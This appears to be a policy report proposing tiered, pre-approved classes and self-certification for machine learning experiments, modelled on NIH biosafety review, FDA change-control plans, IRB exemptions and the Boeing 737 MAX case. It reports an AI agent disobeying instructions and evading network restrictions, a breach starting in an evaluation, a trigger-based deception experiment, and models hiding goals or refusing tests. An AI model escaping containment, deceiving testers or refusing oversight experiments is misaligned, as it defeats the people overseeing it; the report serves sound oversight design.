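Local committees vary a great deal. A national survey, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, attributes this to "vast differences" in the institutions' size, scope and needs. Since June 2025, NIH has required committees to post their minutes online, so outsiders can see some of their work. Southern Research's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes for July 9 2026* lists three conditions that the committee set for a project involving prion protein. Two were to delete answers that the form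 did not require, and the third was to define an abbreviation. The researcher replied that the safety officer had asked for the extra answers. The committee's next meeting was five weeks later.

The University of Alabama's *Project Registration* page allows one day for the committee to deliberate and one to two weeks for processing the documents. After approval, researchers audit their own laboratories every year, and the safety officer inspects them at random.

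Many institutions no longer run their own committees. The share of registered committees run by outside services rose from 35% to 60% between 2019 and 2021, according to *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research*. Gene therapy trials had spread to small clinics that had never needed a committee. A commercial service sees many similar trials and may judge them more consistently than a clinic could, but it probably knows less about each clinic's rooms and staff.

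The minutes also show a gap in what the tiers cover. In December 2025, MRIGlobal (2026), a research organisation, listed a Biosafety Level 3 project under the heading for work exempt from NIH's guidelines. The guidelines apply to engineered genetic material, so an experiment can be exempt from them and still need a high-containment laboratory. MRIGlobal's committee handled the project anyway. An AI developer would create the same gap if it tiered training runs but not evaluations.

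### The reform of 2025 and 2026

NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. It announced the effort on September 9, 2025, then held six regional listening sessions and met with professional groups (NIH, 2025). Participants in one meeting thought that a safety officer or a few committee members could approve some research on their own, but the full committee should review work on Risk Groups 3 and 4, according to NIH's *NESBR Summary* (2026). Researchers there disagreed about whether a microbe's risk group should depend on how easily it spreads. According to the *CSHEMA Summary* (2026), participants told NIH that small institutions often struggle to staff a committee.

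NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft policy on August 19, and the comment period closed on October 19. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the 2024 guidelines still apply. The draft leaves out plants but covers natural pathogens as well as engineered ones, which would close the gap in the MRIGlobal example.

The draft has three tiers, and all of them require approval before an experiment begins. The riskiest research needs approval from both NIH and the local committee, and the middle tier needs approval from the full committee. In the lowest tier, one committee member or a small group can approve an experiment or refer a difficult case to the full committee. The current rules do not permit this delegated review (NIH, 2026).

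The draft would add red tape for some experiments, although NIH says it will remove red tape for low-risk research. A laboratory can now begin creating modified mice at Level 1 as soon as it files a notice, but under the draft it would have to wait for approval. Some exempt experiments with harmless bacteria might need approval too. The draft applies only to research with a known or potential risk to human health, but people could disagree about what that includes. Waiting for one reviewer should at least be much faster than waiting for the next committee meeting.

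The draft would also change the top tier. At present, NIH reserves its own approval mainly for two named dangers, potent toxins and drug resistance. The draft would send NIH any new or emerging microbe that lacks a risk classification, and first requests to lower containment for Risk Groups 3 and 4. A separate White House policy of July 28, 2026 restricts the most dangerous pathogen research. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), it replaced rules based on a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the work's possible consequences.

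Two other proposals would produce better evidence on accidents. One would require institutions to post their incident reports online. The other would let them report near misses confidentially to a new national centre, and NIH promises not to use those reports for enforcement unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. The promise matters because people who expect punishment have good reason not to report a near miss.

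### How far the comparison with machine learning holds

The most useful feature of the NIH system to copy is its separation of the microbe from its containment. A machine learning developer could likewise rate a model's capabilities separately from its access to the internet, company systems and the like, then use both ratings to set an experiment's tier. A strong model in a sealed environment might need less review than a somewhat weaker one with reduced safeguards and internet access. Two scales are too coarse to settle the details of such classes, but researchers could understand the basic scheme quickly.

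NIH's rule about mixed organisms also fits fine-tuned models. A developer could presume that a fine-tuned model keeps all the abilities of the model it came from, and put it in the same tier until someone shows that a lower tier is safe. If fine-tuning adds a dangerous ability, the tier should go up.

The lists of hazards carry over much less well. The tuberculosis bacterium will be about as dangerous next year as it is now, so NIH can spend fourteen months on an amendment. A developer's newest model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked a few months earlier. A model's danger can also change while its weights stay the same, if a researcher gives it better tools or runs many copies together. A list of approved models would therefore need much faster updates and approvals that expire. Biologists have a similar problem with organisms built from many sources, which have no obvious parent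 to look up. The draft policy sends novel, unclassified ones to NIH.

Physical containment is an even weaker parallel. Unlike a virus, an AI agent can find ways around its containment, as OpenAI's speedrun agent did with the restrictions on its network access. A thief can also copy a model's weights without removing the originals, so the developer may not notice the theft. Biosafety levels have published specifications for rooms, equipment and practices, which an inspector can check on a visit. A developer can write similar specifications for a computing environment, but a single configuration error can undo them, as OpenAI found in September 2026. The developer would therefore have to test the barriers continually instead of relying on an annual inspection.

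Speed is also a serious difference, though perhaps a smaller one than it first appears. Biosafety committees generally approve a project, including its organisms and containment, and let the researcher run experiments within it. A developer could register a line of research in the same way, on a form about as short as the five-item one, and let researchers change the learning rate or dataset freely within the approved limits. But one surprising result may take the next experiment outside those limits.

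Finally, NIH does not employ most of the researchers it regulates, and it can cut off an entire institution's funding. It also requires two outsiders on every local committee. An AI developer that reviewed its own experiments would lack these protections unless it created them. Its executives would decide how much power to give reviewers who might delay the company's most valuable research.

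## Defining pre-approved classes of machine learning experiments

NIH can exempt the cloning of a yeast gene because its guidelines specify the host, DNA and culture volume that the exemption covers. An AI developer needs equally definite wording before it lets researchers start work without asking for approval. eWeek quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, as saying that the company's requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see", but OpenAI has not published the categories. The class, triggers and tiers used here are therefore illustrations with invented numbers.

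### What a class definition contains

A pre-approved class has to describe the setting of an experiment as well as the model, so a list of safe models would not be enough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI systems into tiers based on how a system's capability interacts with who can use it and what the consequences could be. It rates software that runs laboratory experiments by itself as high risk because of its autonomy, even if each of its outputs looks ordinary.

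Here is a possible definition for small training runs, the kind that a researcher might launch ten times in a day.

| Part of the definition | Entry for small training runs | How to check it before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Model and measured capability | A new model, or a listed model that scored below the capability limit | Look up the model and its latest test results |
| Compute | At most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for the whole series of runs | Calculate from the model's size and the amount of data |
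| Training data | Datasets on an approved list | Compare the dataset names with the list |
| Training objective | Predicting text, or solving problems with known answers | Read the settings and the scoring code |
| Tools and network access | None | Inspect the computing environment |
| Safeguards switched off | None | Compare the settings with the defaults |
| Destination of weights and outputs | The team's restricted storage | Inspect the storage location and its permissions |
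| Required containment | A named environment with fixed settings | Confirm that the job will run there |
| Exclusions | Data selected for its relevance to weapons or computer intrusion; training meant to produce harmful behaviour | Read the researcher's plan and the data filters |
| Owner | A named risk specialist, with a deputy | Look up who holds the role |

For most language models, a training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The researcher knows both numbers in advance. A model with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1% of the limit. The limit covers the whole series of runs because someone could otherwise split one large run into fifty small ones.

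The other entries also need to be facts that someone can check before the run. The developer wants to know whether the model will learn anything dangerous, but nobody can verify that until training is under way, when the harm may already have happened. So the definition has to use proxies, as NIH does with fractions of a virus's genome. An agent's instructions are a poor proxy, since OpenAI's speedrun agent did not follow its own. Network settings are better evidence, but the developer has to test them, because that agent also got around its network restrictions.

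Measured capability is probably the least reliable entry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the AI developers xAI and Magic set some of their risk thresholds by benchmark scores. Scores are easy to look up, but Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Tiers* that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a system can do and may miss dangers in systems with uneven abilities. The class limit should therefore be well below the score at which the developer would start to worry. Caputo and colleagues also recommend classifying a system repeatedly, starting with an estimate before its main training run. Their tiers are for whole systems, but the early estimate would also help with individual experiments, since researchers sometimes run them on partly trained models.

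Containment requirements are often too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic described the containment for its latest models mostly through broad outcomes and examples, such as building "strong perimeters and access controls". A researcher can't tell whether a particular machine meets that standard. It is much easier to confirm that a job will run in a named environment that has no route to the internet and logs every command.

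For strong models, containment should include monitoring. EconoTimes reports that the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. There is little reason to accept that overhead for a tiny model with no tools, so a good class definition can save compute as well as reviewers' time.

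The owner of a pre-approved class settles disagreements about what its wording means and can suspend the class. The owner should belong to the second line, because a research manager would benefit from a generous reading.

### Lists, scores and yes-or-no triggers

The definition above is mostly a list of what is allowed, and anything it leaves out goes to review. If it omits something harmless, a researcher waits unnecessarily. A developer could instead list what is forbidden and let everything else run, but then any dangerous experiment missing from the list would run without review.

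Biology shows how lists of forbidden items fail. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing them with sequences from known hazards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* puts AI systems that rewrite a sequence while preserving its function in the high tier because the rewritten sequence can evade this screening. A machine learning experiment can likewise be dangerous without resembling anything on a developer's list.

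Researchers will only tolerate allowed lists that are easy to satisfy. The lists should name settings, such as models, datasets and environments, and leave the research idea open, so that a researcher can try a new optimiser without leaving the class. A short list of exclusions is still useful. If a researcher filtered an approved collection of web pages down to those about making nerve agents, the dataset's name would pass the check, but an exclusion would rule out the experiment.

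Some developers might prefer to score experiments. Suppose a reviewer gives 0 to 3 points each for capability, tools, missing safeguards, sensitive data and compute. A frontier model that answers questions about pathogens with its safeguards off gets 3 for capability and 3 for missing safeguards, a total of 6. A long training run of a mediocre model, with some private data and a calculator tool, might get 2 for capability, 1 for tools, 2 for data and 2 for compute, a total of 7. The second experiment scores higher, although the first is probably much more dangerous. Adding points treats each risk as separate, but the danger often comes from a combination. Scoring also encourages researchers to haggle over points.

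With yes-or-no triggers, a single serious property moves an experiment to a higher review tier, even if the experiment uses little compute. These triggers can miss an experiment that is slightly worrying in several ways. A developer can add triggers for the combinations it has thought of, but an overall risk score may catch others.

Caputo and colleagues discuss the more ambitious approach of estimating how likely and how severe each harm is. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They think such estimates suit fields with good records of past harm, such as cybersecurity, and suggest using scenarios when numbers are unavailable. For a single research experiment, hardly anyone could tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance. Triggers are therefore better for choosing the tier, though a rough score could help a reviewer decide which waiting experiments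 to read first.

### How an experiment moves to a higher tier

An illustrative scheme has four tiers. Tier 1 contains pre-approved classes of experiments, which researchers can start at once. Tier 2 requires researchers to give notice when they start, and a reviewer reads the notice within one working day. Tier 3 requires prior approval from one named reviewer, who has two working days to answer. Tier 4 requires prior approval from a panel, whose named chair must answer within ten working days.

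The researcher answers seven questions, and the experiment goes to the highest tier that any answer requires.

| Question | Lowest tier if the answer is "yes" or "unsure" |
|---|---|
| Does the series of runs exceed the compute limit? | 2 |
| Does it use data that is not on the approved list? | 2 |
| Can the model use tools or reach a network? | 2 |
| Will weights or outputs leave restricted storage? | 3 |
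| Does the experiment fall under an exclusion, such as training for harmful behaviour? | 3 |
| Is a normal safeguard switched off? | 3 |
| Is an existing model untested or above the capability limit, or could training take any model above it? | 3 |

The experiment goes to Tier 4 if the answer to the last question is "yes" or "unsure" and so is the answer about tools, exclusions or safeguards.

"Unsure" has to count as "yes" because researchers would otherwise have a reason not to find out. But this sends some harmless experiments to review. If researchers are unsure about each of the seven questions 3% of the time, independently, then 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19%, of harmless experiments will be sent to review. A developer with 99 experiments a week, 20 of which need review, would have to review about 15 more. The class owner should treat each "unsure" as a sign that a question may be badly worded,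 and rewrite the questions that often confuse people.

A named reviewer should be responsible for meeting each deadline, because a request sent to a shared inbox can easily go unanswered. The reviewer may approve, refuse or ask a specific question. In Tiers 3 and 4, a missed deadline should never count as approval, since dangerous experiments would then be easiest to start when reviewers are most overloaded. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request should go to their deputy and then to the head of the risk function. If reviewers often miss deadlines, the developer needs more reviewers or wider pre-approved classes.

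The same questions apply whenever the researcher changes the experiment. For example, someone who gives a Tier 1 model a web browser has to stop and file a notice. A reviewer may also move an experiment to a lower tier after reading the details, but should record why, because the reason may be a good basis for a new class.

### Sorting five experiments

The first experiment is an ablation. A researcher removes one component from the 100-million-weight model described above, trains the modified model on a listed public dataset and compares the result with the original. The run is far below the compute limit, and the model has no tools or network access. All seven answers are "no", so the experiment is in Tier 1 and starts immediately. Reviewers would rarely disagree about this, unless the component is a filter that keeps text about weapons out of the training data. One reviewer might call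 the filter a safeguard, and another might reply that such a small model couldn't make use of the text.

Next, a researcher fine-tunes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The model has 8 billion weights and tested below the capability limit. The training data is 20 million tokens of published chemistry papers, so the run takes about 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, slightly fewer than the ablation. But the papers are not on the approved list, so the experiment goes to Tier 2 and the researcher files a notice. One reviewer might be satisfied because the model and papers are public and anyone could repeat the work. Another might worry that the papers include recipes for toxic chemicals, and that a model trained on them would be more useful to a poisoner than the papers are. They could settle much of this by checking the papers against a list of such chemicals. Training may finish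 before the check is complete, but the weights will still be in restricted storage.

The third researcher wants to train a model with 1 billion weights to lie about its goals whenever a certain phrase appears, in order to test methods of detecting deception. This is training for harmful behaviour, so it falls in Tier 3 and needs one reviewer's approval. Reviewers may disagree about what counts as harmful, since a model that learns to bluff at poker also deceives. They may also doubt that such a small model could hurt anyone. The more likely accident is that a colleague uses the model without knowing it was trained to lie, or that its lies end up in another model's training data. The reviewer could approve the experiment on condition that the researcher labels the weights and keeps the outputs separate from other training data. After several such approvals, the class owner might write a new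 class for small models trained to deceive. The same training on a frontier model would go to Tier 4.

Training a frontier agent with reinforcement learning exceeds the compute limit, gives the model tools and starts with a model above the capability limit, so the combination rule sends it to Tier 4. Suppose the agent can write programs and search a saved copy of the web. One reviewer may say it has no network access because the copy is offline. Another may notice that the agent installs software from an internal server that connects to the internet. The second reviewer's doubt is enough for the answer on network access to count as "yes". The reviewers may also disagree about how much one approval covers, because the run could last for weeks and the researchers will want to change the tasks and scoring during it. The panel can't approve every change without stalling the run, but its approval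 would be meaningless if the researchers could change anything.

The last experiment is a dangerous-capability test, in which a frontier model with its safeguards off tries to break into an imitation company network. The test involves no training and takes a few hours, so a scheme based on compute alone would give it the lightest review. Here it goes to Tier 4 because of the model's capability, its tools and the missing safeguards. A reviewer could reasonably object that a ten-day wait delays the developer's discovery of an ability the model may already have. Another could answer that evaluations can themselves be dangerous, since the Hugging Face break-in began in one. The panel could approve the test procedure once, including the targets, isolation and stopping conditions, and let one reviewer clear each new version of the model. But a newer version might escape from an environment that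 held the last one, so the panel's approval would need an expiry date.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has faced a similar problem with devices that contain AI. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward when the manufacturer wants to keep retraining the software. In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to approve planned changes in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, and Congress put it into law in 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

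The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the current version (2025) keeps them. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol will control those risks.

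The FDA wants a manufacturer's plan for changing a device to cover a limited number of specific, testable changes that keep the device's intended use. If a retrained model fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave that change out, though it may test again if the cause was unrelated to the plan. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If it compared only with the previous version, it could miss a ten-point drop in accuracy that built up over ten updates, each losing one percentage point. Breaking the plan can lead to consequences such as seizure of the device.

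The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical cases. Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions may move to new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications, but moving to a heat-sensing camera needs a new submission. In another case, a manufacturer retrains a ventilator program as planned, but has to determine the correct answers by a different standard from the one in the protocol. Although the plan listed this change, it probably needs a new submission because the manufacturer didn't follow the agreed method.

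The most relevant case for machine learning research involves a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it and finds that the new model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't claim this ability under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. An AI developer could similarly remove a model from its pre-approved class when it gains an unplanned ability. But the device manufacturer finds the new ability before the update reaches any patient, while a frontier agent might use a new ability during training. The agent's containment must therefore be strong enough for the abilities it could plausibly gain, as well as those it has at the start.

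This kind of plan would help with the frontier training run above. The panel could approve a range of learning rates, new coding tasks from the same source, and a maximum amount of compute. It could require the researchers to compare the model regularly with both the starting model and the previous version, and to halt the run if any test fails. The researchers could then make dozens of changes under one approval, but they would have to return to the panel to add a new tool.

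Manufacturers have used these plans for real updates, including one to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on data from patients outside its training set. It also had to do no worse than the previous version within patient subgroups.

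Even so, few devices have a plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. For 72% of the plans, public documents mentioned all four elements the study looked for, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues see the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that a plan can include only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to adopt such plans, points out that this foresight is often impossible for innovative devices.

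Use of these plans may be growing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries mentioned continuous monitoring or set a trigger for retraining when performance drifts, and outsiders can't check whether the full plans do.

Research is even harder to predict, although researchers can usually say which model, data and environment they will use over the next month. The low uptake also suggests that advance approval may go unused if getting it takes too much work. Device manufacturers have to write their own plans, but an AI developer's risk function could write the common classes itself, so that researchers only have to choose one.

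### Proposals for reviewing AI experiments

Published proposals for reviewing AI research mostly involve committees or laws rather than classes of experiment. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposed a dedicated ethics committee for the field. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes a university board that handled 41 proposals in its first year. The board considered harms to society, which IRBs generally leave out, and researchers could not receive money from a major AI funding programme until they had completed its process. Withholding money gives a board power, but a grant proposal comes too early to describe most of the experiments the grant will fund.

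*Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines two ways the American government could restrict dangerous AI research, by requiring approval for it or by classifying it as secret. The paper supports both but says they would probably face legal obstacles. Classification could amount to a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which courts allow only in narrow circumstances. Approval rules would have to go through the slow process of agency rulemaking. A government would also need to define the experiments it wanted to control, and checkable conditions like those above would be easier to enforce than a general ban on dangerous research.

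Other proposals would protect the AI systems that researchers experiment on. *Seeking feedback and collaborators for an AI welfare project*, by a public health physician with long experience in human-subjects research, argues that safety evaluations routinely do things to models that would need consent or ethical review if done to a person or an animal. The physician proposes a panel of AI models from different lineages to review evaluations for welfare concerns.

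A more detailed proposal would adapt the IRB itself, perhaps as a developer's voluntary policy. Researchers would watch for signs of distress in a model and might tell it afterwards if they had deceived it. They might also let it refuse a small share of experiments. One reason is that AI systems might have interests that matter morally. The other is that a developer may someday want to offer a deal to a model whose goals conflict with the developer's, and the model will have less reason to believe the offer if developers have a record of making false ones in tests.

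Letting a model refuse experiments is the hardest of these ideas to adopt. A model that was hiding its goals could refuse the experiments most likely to expose them and give reasons that nobody can check. Some experiments also have to deceive the model, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. It is unsettled whether current models have any welfare to protect, so requiring prior approval on these grounds would slow safety research for an uncertain benefit. A developer could instead ask on the Tier 1 form whether the experiment deceives the model or puts it in a distressing situation, and use the answers to learn how common such experiments are.

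## Self-certification by researchers

A Tier 1 experiment starts without waiting for a reviewer, so the researcher has to decide whether it belongs in Tier 1. Self-certification is very fast, but it is easy to get wrong because the person deciding usually wants the experiment to run.

### What to ask

To self-certify an experiment, the researcher fills in a short form about the run, names the pre-approved class that covers it, accepts responsibility for the answers and starts the run. The developer keeps the form with the researcher's name, the date, the job ID and the version of the class definition then in force. An auditor can later compare the form with what ran and judge the experiment by the rules that applied at the time.

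A researcher who launches ten runs a day would need most of an hour to fill out a five-minute form for each one. One certificate should therefore cover a series of similar runs, as the compute limit in the earlier example does.

The questions should be about facts of the run. "Is this experiment low risk?" is a poor question because nearly everyone will answer yes, and a researcher whose experiment causes an accident can always say it had looked safe. Better questions have answers that differ between experiments and that someone can check afterwards.

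| Vague question | Factual question | Record that could contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model low risk? | Which model will the job load? | The job's settings |
| Is the training data safe? | Which datasets will you use, and how have you filtered them? | The log of files that the job read |
| Is the experiment isolated? | Which addresses can the job reach? | The network log |
| Are suitable safeguards in place? | Which default safeguards have you switched off? | A comparison with the default settings |
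| Will you handle the results responsibly? | Where will the weights and outputs go, and who can read them? | The storage permissions |

Software can fill in the parts of the form that are already on record, such as the name of the model. It should leave blank whatever only the researcher knows, because busy people tend to accept an answer that is already there. A form that needs only a signature is a formality, and so is one that asks researchers to confirm that they have followed all company policies, since few will have reread the policies before signing.

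Researchers should take responsibility for answering truthfully and for stopping to update the form if the facts change. They can't sensibly promise that nothing will go wrong, because an agent may disobey its instructions, as OpenAI's speedrun agent did.

### Mistakes, wishful thinking and lies

Some wrong certificates are honest mistakes. For example, a researcher may use a dataset without knowing that the class owner has removed it from the approved list. Clearer questions, worked examples, automatic lookups and a quick way to ask the class owner should prevent many of these mistakes. Punishment would do little good, because the researcher was already trying to answer correctly. It would also give researchers a reason not to report their own mistakes when they discover them.

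Motivated optimism is harder to notice, even for the person doing it. Suppose a researcher with a Friday deadline is testing an agent that can reach the internet only through an internal server. The researcher may sincerely conclude that the agent has no network access, though they might have concluded the opposite about another team's agent. The form can leave less room for interpretation by asking which addresses the agent can reach, and someone with no stake in the answer can decide borderline cases. The form can also record when a researcher changes an answer from "yes" to "no" after learning that "yes" means a delay. Many of these changes will be honest corrections, but a reviewer could read through a week of them quickly.

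A researcher may also lie, for example by reporting that a model's safeguards are on after switching them off. The developer needs records that the researcher can't edit, and a real chance that an audit will find the lie and lead to a penalty. Rewording the question won't help, because the researcher who lied already understood it.

The direction of the errors gives some indication of their cause. Confused researchers should sometimes send harmless experiments to review and sometimes let risky ones through. Since most experiments are harmless, confusion would probably put more experiments in too high a tier than in too low a one. If nearly all the errors put experiments in too low a tier, optimism or lying is more likely.

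### Exemption decisions in medical research

American rules exempt some low-risk research on people, such as many surveys, from full IRB review, but they do not specify who decides whether a study qualifies. OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination FAQs*, from the federal office that oversees such research, recommends that investigators not make the decision independently, because of the potential conflict of interest. However, OHRP has also confirmed that the rules do not require a second person to be involved, as long as the decisions are accurate.

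In 2015, the government proposed changes to the Common Rule, its main policy for protecting human subjects, including a web-based tool that would determine whether a study was exempt. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* reports that the tool was controversial, and that researchers said they could not support it because they had not been able to review and validate it. One IRB professional quoted in *Changes to Common Rule would change exemptions* worried that researchers would visit a website, declare themselves exempt "and then go away". They would miss the informal advice about consent that an IRB can offer even when a study is exempt. Researchers at an AI developer could miss similar advice, so the developer's self-certification form should name a reviewer who will answer questions without opening a formal review.

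The government dropped several proposals from the final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017). The rule did not mandate a decision tool, partly because none was in wide use, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. CITI Program's *Final Rule Material Changes to Exempt Determination Process* (2018) notes that the rule still did not restrict who could decide whether a study was exempt, which left universities free to set their own policies.

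The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal money, launched a pilot of an exemption tool for investigators in 2014. According to Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, the pilot compared the result of a short form with an IRB staff member's decision, in the hope that investigators could eventually make their own exemption decisions and leave the IRB more time for riskier studies.

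An AI developer could run the same comparison before letting anyone self-certify. It should measure the share of experiments needing review that researchers miss, because overall agreement with the reviewers would be misleading. For the developer with 99 experiments a week, 20 of which need review, a form that exempted everything would match the reviewers' decisions on 80% of experiments. If researchers correctly classified all 79 harmless experiments and 18 of the other 20, they would agree with the reviewers 98% of the time, but two experiments a week, or about a hundred a year, would start without the review they need.

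The reviewers' decisions are an imperfect standard too, since ethics committees often disagree about the same protocol. Two reviewers should independently classify some of the same experiments to measure how often they agree, because researchers are unlikely to agree with reviewers more often than that.

Some universities let researchers decide, within limits, whether their own studies qualify as exempt. At UC Irvine, researchers can use an Exempt Self-Determination Tool, but must apply to the IRB for studies that don't qualify for it. Teachers College, a graduate school of education in New York, planned to let investigators issue their own exemption letters for some projects after completing an online form, and to check a sample of them. Purdue University does not let investigators decide "entirely independently", but its IRB may design procedures for them that reduce conflicts of interest.

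The University of Wisconsin–Madison built a tool for a related decision, whether a project to improve the quality of care counts as research on human subjects. Relias Media's *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* reports that submissions to the IRB "dropped dramatically". This is good evidence that self-certification can save reviewers' time. It is little evidence of accuracy, because submissions would also drop if the tool wrongly classified research as quality improvement.

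### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has delegated some of its work for more than fifty years. Boeing now appoints employees to check the company's work against FAA requirements on the agency's behalf. These employees belong to a separate unit of the company, so a researcher who certifies their own experiment has even less independence than they do.

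Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found that the FAA had delegated too much of the certification work to Boeing. Delegation was supposed to cover well-understood or low-risk designs, while the FAA stayed directly involved in novel and safety-critical ones. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX (32%). By November 2016, four months before final approval, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The safety documents for MCAS were among those the FAA first kept and later delegated.

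The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, for about 1,500 Boeing representatives. An AI developer with too few reviewers would face the same temptation to widen its pre-approved classes gradually. It should widen a class only through a recorded decision by the class owner, who can explain why the new experiments are safe enough.

The MCAS case also shows motivated classification. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to a "greater certification and training impact". According to the committee, a Boeing representative approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. Boeing later pointed out that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but according to the same record, this was for internal use. An AI developer's form should therefore have questions about what a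 system can do rather than whether it is new, because researchers can more easily argue about newness.

Some of the most important facts never reached the FAA. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew this and did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to. In 2016, another representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and the concern never reached the FAA.

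A form with only factual questions would have the same weakness, since it would cover only the hazards its designers thought of. The form should also include questions about whether anything in earlier runs surprised the researcher and whether a colleague has raised a safety concern. The answers should go straight to the second line. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between its representatives and the FAA's experts, which reduced the number of questions the experts received but also kept them from hearing about problems.

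Pressure from managers may have discouraged people from speaking up. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General later concluded that Boeing's system did not ensure that these employees were independent enough, though it also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX. An earlier audit had found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up paperwork errors and other minor problems rather than serious safety issues. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it checked that forms were complete but not that they were accurate.

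Delegation has a better overall record than the MAX suggests. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But many of the aircraft in service had older designs. The House committee also thinks the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

The FAA has since tested whether it can trust Boeing with more routine work. It had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing issue them again, citing better quality. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell points out that the FAA's own data showed quality declining. Before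 senior officials could approve the request, part of the fuselage of an Alaska Airlines aircraft blew out in flight.

The second attempt was more careful. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of comparable findings about production quality, the agency restored Boeing's authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The comparison was imperfect because Boeing presumably knew which weeks were its own, and the announcement gives no figures. Still, an AI developer could run a similar comparison by letting a team self-certify in some weeks and having reviewers classify its experiments in others. If risky experiments turned up in Tier 1 more often in the self-certified weeks, the team would not be ready to self-certify.

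The FAA did not extend this trust to new designs. When it approved the MAX-7, a new version of the aircraft, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other novel, complex or safety-critical areas.

### Does responsibility make people more careful?

Supporters of self-certification can argue that researchers know their experiments better than any reviewer, and that people take more care over something they have signed for. The Boeing case supports the first claim, because Boeing's representatives spotted serious problems with MCAS that the FAA's specialists, who knew less about the system, had missed. But an AI researcher who knows exactly how a model is trained may know little about the security of the network it runs on, or about what a poisoner could do with its answers.

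Whether responsibility makes people careful seems to depend on whom they answer to. The House committee cites a former Boeing engineer who had worked under the current system and an older one, in which representatives dealt with the FAA directly. The engineer recalled that under the older system, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they failed to decide as the FAA would. This is one person's memory, and the threat may have been weaker than it felt, since the FAA seldom removed representatives and in one case took more than three years to act on its concerns.

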